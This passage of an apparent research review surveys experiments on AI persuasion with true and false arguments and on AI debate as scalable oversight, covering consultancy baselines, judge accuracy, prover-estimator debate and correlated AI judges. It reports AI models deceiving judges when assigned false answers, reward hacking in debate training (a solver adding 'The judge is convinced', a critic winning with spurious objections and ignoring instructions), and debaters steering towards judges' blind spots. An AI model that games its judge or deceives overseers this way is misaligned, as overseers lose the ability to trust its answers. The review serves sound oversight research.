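Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive on both sides. In the first experiment, participants rated its arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them. Results for Claude, Gemini and Grok varied, with no consistent advantage for the truth. When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them instead, so belief in them fell by 14 points.

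The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments against a theory also lowered the proportion of people who said they would share a supportive post online by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that proportion by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and had no clear effect with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately find plausible.

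When a chatbot corrected the first experiment's false claims in a second conversation, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But the chatbot promoting the theory couldn't reply to the correction, and nobody had opposed it in the first conversation. These experiments therefore compare one-sided arguments for truth and falsehood, and can't show how an opponent would change the results.

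Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims helped, partly because it failed or refused to make the case in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote a theory, it was still somewhat persuasive, because it could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context. This is the selective disclosure studied in persuasion games, and a fact-checker who examines each sentence separately may find nothing wrong.

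False claims may not make a chatbot more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of political arguments, found that the most persuasive set-ups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. But once the study accounted for the total number of claims, it found no evidence that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. A chatbot may simply make more mistakes when it tries to produce more facts.

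### Quizzes with known answers

Conspiracy theories are a rough test of whether truth has an advantage, since a few may be true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used two-choice questions with known answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

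People working alone got 70 percent of the questions right. That rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78 and 62 percent. Claude therefore lowered accuracy slightly more when deceptive than it raised it when truthful, and a quiz taker who didn't know which to expect would on average have done about as well alone.

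These figures understate how persuasive the truthful arguments were, because most people would have answered correctly anyway, which left deceptive persuaders more answers to change. Claude's truthful arguments removed the equivalent of 41 percent of the mistakes people would have made alone, while its deceptive arguments spoiled the equivalent of 22 percent of their correct answers. For human persuaders, the figures were 26 and 11 percent. This comparison is also flawed, because people may have been less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to change them.

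### What gives the truth an advantage

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) were able to take confidence into account. Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In 677 conversations where the participant initially disagreed with an AI adviser, the adviser won 81 percent of the time when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong.

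Nearly all of this 10-point advantage came from people who were confident. The estimated advantage was about 1 point among those who were 50 percent confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident. Confident people were hard to talk out of right answers, but when they were wrong, they were not much harder to correct than unsure people. Confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 percent of answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The people who resisted false arguments presumably knew something that helped them see the flaws, so argument may be a poor way to inform people who know little about a subject.

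A correct answer also had an advantage only when it came with an argument. In one of the experiments, when participants got no feedback, AI advisers that argued for their answers won 81 percent of the disagreements in the first four conversations when they were right and 48 percent when they were wrong. Advisers that only stated an answer won 25 percent when right and 32 percent when wrong. Boudreau and McCubbins's participants also did better when experts gave reasons, at least on easy problems.

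Some false answers are particularly hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54 percent of conversations. It almost never did so when arguing for a true answer. The true answer has an advantage when one line of arithmetic can refute the false one, just as it does when a jury or a group of students discusses a highly demonstrable problem.

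More skilled advocates may reduce that help. In the last experiment, human advisers won 65 percent of final disagreements when they were right and 33 percent when they were wrong. GPT-5 won 78 percent when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. Its gap was smaller, at 15 points compared with 32 for humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Humans had particular trouble defending answers they had thought were false, so a reluctance to deceive may explain some of their larger gap.

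People can also protect themselves by learning whom to trust, but Jones and colleagues found that they needed to be told the right answers. In one experiment, an AI adviser was either right in four straight conversations or wrong in all four, then argued for a false answer against someone who had been confident of the true one. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67 percent of them and the one with the bad record 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In most public disputes, the audience gets no such feedback.

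## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

The AI advisers in the last section argued alone, and people often believed them when the advisers were wrong. AI debate gives each adviser an opponent. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the original protocol:

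1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

The debates are mainly a way to train the systems to avoid answers that a rival could discredit. After training, a system can state its answer without a debate. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a claim to test.

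Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of everything about both places. With ideal debaters, a short exchange could settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly.

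In the original protocol, neither debater has to defend a false answer. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The truth advantage is then twice the judge's accuracy, minus one.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple form of debate using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit, a liar named a different one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal, which they could not alter. The honest player won for 88.9 percent of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

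When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 percent. Committing the liar to one story helped the honest player, much as having the witness repeat his claim about the moonlight helped Lincoln. But pixels are verifiable evidence, so this experiment is closer to a persuasion game than to an argument in words.

### The usual comparison

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge sees a question and two possible answers. The researchers assign the consultant one of the answers at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge and the consultant then take turns, and the judge can ask questions before choosing an answer. The consultant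 may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can receive the same amount of argument in both formats.

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single AI consultant, which is assigned the right or wrong answer at random. Michael and colleagues intend this as a worst case of training AI systems on human approval, which may teach them to sound truthful without being truthful. But it is an easy baseline for debate to beat, since an ordinary AI assistant doesn't argue for the wrong answer half the time. Some later researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it reached itself.

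### Stories hidden from the judge

The first experiments with written arguments used people instead of AI systems as debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Judges had 90 seconds to look through the story. They did better when they also saw short quotations the writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments didn't help further.

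Later that year, Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument on each side and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered correctly 72 percent of the time with the arguments and 75 percent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

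Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but didn't let the judges see the story at all. Their debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. In half of the mistakes judges made after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent could have quoted.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues later got good results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). At each turn, one model wrote 16 drafts and another picked the most persuasive. The table compares the two studies.

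| Study | Debaters | Judges | Question only (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate didn't help with GPT-4 in the earlier study, partly because GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges could usually see through it without an opponent's help. Judges reached the right answer 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, compared with 60 percent when human consultants did.

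The most encouraging result for debate is that, as Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, model judges became more accurate when they heard two opposed debaters and less accurate when they heard a lone consultant. Extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, perhaps because the stories contained better evidence for the right answer and a skilled debater could find it.

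In earlier research, people who had read the stories got 89 percent right, and human judges in these debates did about as well. But the debaters quoted from a source they couldn't alter. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, list three explanations that Michael and colleagues had offered for why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues' debates were longer, and their judges couldn't read the story but could ask questions. The questions probably mattered least, because Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well without asking any. In their own experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves,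 which made judges more accurate.

Hiding the story from the judge seems to have mattered a great deal. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, code and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could even make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Without a hidden text to quote, the debaters couldn't give the judge new facts and had to improve its reasoning instead.

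### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly any of the judges in the story experiments had a view beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 Americans with strong beliefs about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. These judges rated factual claims about the disease as true or false, before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources.

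| Judges | Debate: before → after (% correct) | Consultancy: before → after (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear among mainstream judges but could have been due to chance among sceptical ones.

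The lone consultant corrected 75 percent of the judges who started with the wrong answer when it argued for the right one, but when it argued for the wrong answer, it persuaded 51 percent of those who started out right to switch. Overall, judges were right in about 84 percent of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37 percent with an untruthful one. Truth had an advantage even without an opposing debater, as it did in the last section when AI advisers argued with confident people. But a judge who doesn't know which kind of consultant to expect gains nothing on average.

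*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of biological molecules). Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate about them and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

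The rise is statistically significant, but 57.6 percent isn't far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, which gives a range of roughly 47 to 68 percent once the margin of error is included. The truth advantage was about 15 points, compared with 76 for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. The group may also have started unusually low by chance. If so, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people who are guessing tend to score closer to 50 percent when asked again.

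Two other groups in the experiment make the result more convincing. Both also read debates before discussing them, one with other people and the other with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in the first group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the second. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, the share of correct answers rose from about 48 to 59 percent, which is clearly better than chance but a modest improvement.

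Rhetoric can also move human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. The debates were chosen because they had already swayed model judges.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent accuracy after reading the debates Carro and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The stronger models probably knew most of the answers already, so they had little to learn from the debates. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate Claude Opus's arguments.

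When the researchers instructed judges to start from a true or false belief about the topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly after the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. These instructions imitate belief imperfectly, because a model that keeps a false answer may be following them rather than failing to recognize the better argument.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined people's answers into group verdicts. A simple majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after them. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8 percent before and 65.3 percent after, the highest accuracy for people in the experiment. Both post-debate figures roughly match Condorcet's formula, which gives about 66 percent for a majority of three people who are each right 61 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently.

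A few minutes of discussion did not make people more accurate. Those who discussed the debate were right 63.0 percent of the time beforehand and 62.2 percent afterwards.

Discussion among AI judges could do harm. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one. The copies discussed the question after the debate. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers when the panel didn't have to agree. The mixed panels contained different models.

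| Panel | Gave up a right answer (%) | Gave up a wrong answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. The opposite was true in mixed panels, though the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent. But the judges in mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds made the difference.

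Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably help. Copies of a model share many of its errors, so extra copies often repeat a mistake instead of correcting it.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to work out why results differ so much when the judge can see the whole problem. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

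Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well just by approving everything. They also examined transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Debater and judge | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
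| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4* | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2* | 67 | 53 |

(With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.)

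Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Because no pairing met only one of these two conditions, the experiment can't show whether one would have been enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which might explain part of the difference.

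The improvement came mostly from recognising incorrect solutions. When a proposer defends its own work, a judge is more inclined to approve it, whether or not it is right, but a good critic can point to a specific input on which a program fails. Courts hope for the same sensitisation from an opposing expert. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain.

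Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two models rebut each other afterwards changed few verdicts. In the successful pairings, the full and shortened debates led to the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. So someone who only wants to check an answer might do just as well with a single independent critique, which takes less computation. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where debaters can learn from them.

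### Training with debate

Most of these experiments used models that nobody had trained to debate. Training is harder on the judge because the models keep adapting to whatever wins. When a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

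In the comparison condition, a Gemini model solved maths problems and a weaker Gemini model judged whether its answers were right. In the debate condition, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, apart from any penalties for format or length. The researchers kept the right answers out of the training and used them only to measure progress.

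Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. Training on the right answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more useful than the higher peak, since someone without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

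But debate worked only with strict word limits on the critic. In early trials without them, the critic soon won nearly every round, even when the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by the AI researchers Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training with a critic made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

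The critic's incentives also overrode its instructions. In one version, the researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training it rarely did so. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned only slowly. A separate test showed that the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge.

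Letting the solver reply to the critic made a weaker judge more reliable but made no difference with the stronger judge. The researchers had made the weaker judge easier to exploit by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add little, perhaps because their successful judges could check the critic's objections for themselves.

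### Larger gaps in ability

Debate that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the debaters may fail when the judge is much weaker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how models of different abilities performed in debate and three other oversight games, then used the results to calculate what would happen with larger gaps in ability. They expressed ability in Elo points, the units of a chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

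"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" considers a chain of supervision in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points between overseer and overseen, it estimates that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent in the other three games. The success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. These estimates depend on the paper's mathematical model as well as the games, and the four games differ in more than the form of oversight, so the results don't show that debate would have the same lead in other tasks.

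## Which features of courts carry over to AI debate

AI debate has the basic structure of a trial, but its designers can control things that a court can't, such as how skilled the advocates are and how often they practise. The table shows which features of a fair trial AI debate has, lacks or could have.

| Feature | Does AI debate have it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal advocates | Yes | Both debaters can be copies of one model, although one may have the harder case to argue. |
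| Equal access to evidence | Mostly | Two copies know the same things, so neither can hide a fact from the other, but neither can supply a fact that both lack. |
| Checkable claims | Sometimes | A judge can check a quotation or a line of code, but not a forecast or an opinion about what matters most. |
| Penalties for lying | It could | Training can punish the lies that a judge catches, but it rewards the ones that a judge misses. |
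| Right to reply | Yes | Designers can allow as many replies as the judge has time to read. |
| Several independent judges | It lacks independence | Extra judges are cheap, but copies of a model repeat each other's mistakes and people share many biases. |
| Burden of proof | It could | The rules can reject any answer that its defender fails to establish. |

### Advantages over a courtroom

Murder defendants in Philadelphia fared much better with one kind of lawyer than with another, and Michael and colleagues note that American prosecutors tend to have more resources than the defence. In AI debate, two copies of one model have the same skill and can have the same budget. Neither can rely on the other lacking information, as the prosecution could when it withheld evidence from Michael Morton's lawyers.

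A debate can also narrow a large dispute to something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a long change to a computer program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first model cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version, whereas a jury usually has to weigh the whole case.

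Finally, debaters can practise against each other many thousands of times. A lie that wins early in training may stop working once the opponent learns to expose it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies out of their mathematical model because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and punish it. Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

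### Where the comparison breaks down

This argument works only for lies that the judge can recognise, because training rewards whatever convinces the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a maths solver without a critic, it learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its solutions. A model in training can try thousands of tricks on the same judge and keep the ones that work, whereas a lawyer can try a trick on only a limited number of juries, each of them different.

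The gap in ability between debaters and judge could also be much larger in AI debate than in court. Lawyers argue better than most jurors, but jurors can still follow much of what they say. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports such a threshold for AI judges. Nobody knows where the threshold is for people judging systems far more capable than themselves.

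Two copies of a model are evenly matched, but they also have the same blind spots. If one copy cites a false statistic, the other has probably learned it too and won't dispute it. Rival expert witnesses may have trained in different places and read different things. Designers could use two different models instead, but the debaters would then be less evenly matched.

### Questions that favour the truth

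Kovařík and Carey ask when honesty would win even if both debaters played perfectly. In their model, the answer to a question depends on a list of facts, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater proposes an answer, and they take turns revealing facts that the judge can verify. The judge reasons perfectly but hears only *N* facts from each side. A debater does well if the judge's final estimate is closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

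The truth wins if the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound, and each debater can show the judge ten bolts. If the bridge is safe, the honest debater can show ten sound bolts, but its opponent can decline to show the other ten. A judge who thinks each unseen bolt has a 10 percent chance of being loose will then see only about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that the bridge is safe. If the bridge is unsafe, the honest debater can win by showing one loose bolt.

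Other debates are unstable, meaning that the result depends on when the debate stops. An example is a debate about whether a lamp is on, where the lamp has 20 switches that each reverse it and the judge assumes that nobody has touched a switch unless a debater shows otherwise. Each time a debater reveals a flipped switch, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer.

A debater can also distract the judge by raising a plausible problem that takes several turns to explain away. The honest debater uses up its turns on the explanation, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the rest of its case.

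Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence, and the speaking order makes no difference. The judge's remaining error depends on how unequal the two sides' unused evidence is, because equal amounts cancel out, as two one-sided exhibits could in the models of litigation described earlier.

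Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test based on this result. If reversing the speaking order makes a large difference, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth well. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, people identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. These debates appear to fail the test, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the true side spoke first may simply have been easier.

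### Flaws that nobody can find

Refuting a one-sentence false claim can take a chapter. The longer the refutation, the more chances an opponent has to find something that sounds wrong. If a judge accepts each step of an honest explanation 95 percent of the time, the judge will accept every step of a 20-step explanation only about 36 percent of the time.

Debate offers a partial answer, because the honest side has to defend only the step that its opponent disputes. When the false side gives a long argument, the honest side has to attack only one bad step, but it must know which one is bad.

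In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it arose in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. It splits the possible factors up to 90 into nine ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can win by finding that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and pointing to the range from 81 to 90.

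Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges, the opponent picks one, and the debater splits that range into ten more. The opponent has to guess the right range about 300 times in a row, so it will almost certainly dispute a true statement and lose, even though it was right about the number. Like Mr Right without a clue in the experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues, it doesn't know where to attack.

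Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. The prover gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

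Suppose the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor but has no idea which. It gives each range a 90 percent chance of being empty, while remaining certain that the number isn't prime. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

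The prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest estimator can make the prover's average reward depend almost entirely on how often its original answers are right. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover to do this, but the extra amount is manageable if each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the ten-way split above would be a poor choice in practice.

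Second, an honest prover can win against any estimator, provided that it knows the answer to every smaller claim and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the smaller claims can't cast much doubt on the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρε*,

where a lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 100 steps, all of them essential, it is 100.

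The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is also very small. With *ρ* at 4 and five levels of smaller claims, it is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected the theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a later protocol in which the opponent only has to understand the argument well enough to question the parts that matter most to the conclusion. It doesn't have to know whether the smaller answers are right. The paper also proves that debates of this kind can't efficiently settle questions whose answers are too sensitive to small errors, at least if the protocol can use the human judge only to answer questions.

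### Who has to prove what

Prover-estimator debate places the burden of proof on the prover, because an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. This seems reasonable if, as in a criminal trial, wrongly accepting a claim would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies the burden of proof in a simpler setting, where a person questions one AI system about its claim. The person accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails a single check or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes, so each extra check is another chance for error.

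Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and wrongly rejects a true claim 2 percent of the time, because the system answers badly or the person makes a mistake. If the checks are independent, 3 percent of false claims and 90 percent of true ones pass all five of five checks. With ten checks, only 0.1 percent of false claims pass them all, but the share of true claims that pass falls to 82 percent.

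The person also needs to know how likely a check is to expose a false claim. If a conference timetable must meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the problem. Passing ten such checks would be almost no evidence that the timetable works.

### Judges with predictable weaknesses

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate assume that the judge answers the final question correctly, but some final questions may be matters of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this. Breaking up the original question still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but nobody knows how often that is the case in this kind of research.

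Random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones, because designers can ask the same question several times. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge answers 99 percent of ordinary questions correctly. If training teaches the debaters to finish on the kinds of question the judge gets wrong, the judge could be wrong in most debates, and an accuracy test with ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

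The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small share of the judge's answers. The claim then survives only if the argument for it would hold even with that many mistakes. But designers have to decide which set of questions to measure the share against. If it is 1 percent of all possible questions, the attacker could use all its overrules on the few that decide this claim, and defeat the claim even if it is true. Designers would also need to know how often people are wrong, which is hard to measure on questions with no known answers. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people make the judgements that AI training depends on.

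Voudouris suggests using juries as a partial remedy, but warns that a majority vote can make the result worse if jurors share a bias, as with the convincing liar described earlier. AI juries have this problem to an extreme degree. If *r* is the correlation between judges' errors, the average vote of *n* judges is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of copies of a Qwen3 model, and about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are worth about 1.04 independent ones. At 0.68, they are worth about 1.4.

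Using different models as judges has limited benefit. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a majority of five AI judges matched human votes no better than the best single judge did. The paper also describes an analysis by Arena, a service where people vote for the better of two AI answers. When all twelve AI judges preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. The voters may have been wrong or had different tastes, but unanimous AI judges are a poor guide to what a person would decide.

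### Borrowing the rules of evidence

AI researchers could borrow the rules that courts have developed, through long experience, to limit misleading arguments. American federal courts restrict second-hand statements, the use of someone's character as evidence that he acted in keeping with it, and attempts to discredit witnesses by bringing up old convictions or religious beliefs. Designers could train debaters to avoid similar arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. The mediator would have an advantage over a trial judge, who often has to tell jurors to ignore something they have already heard.

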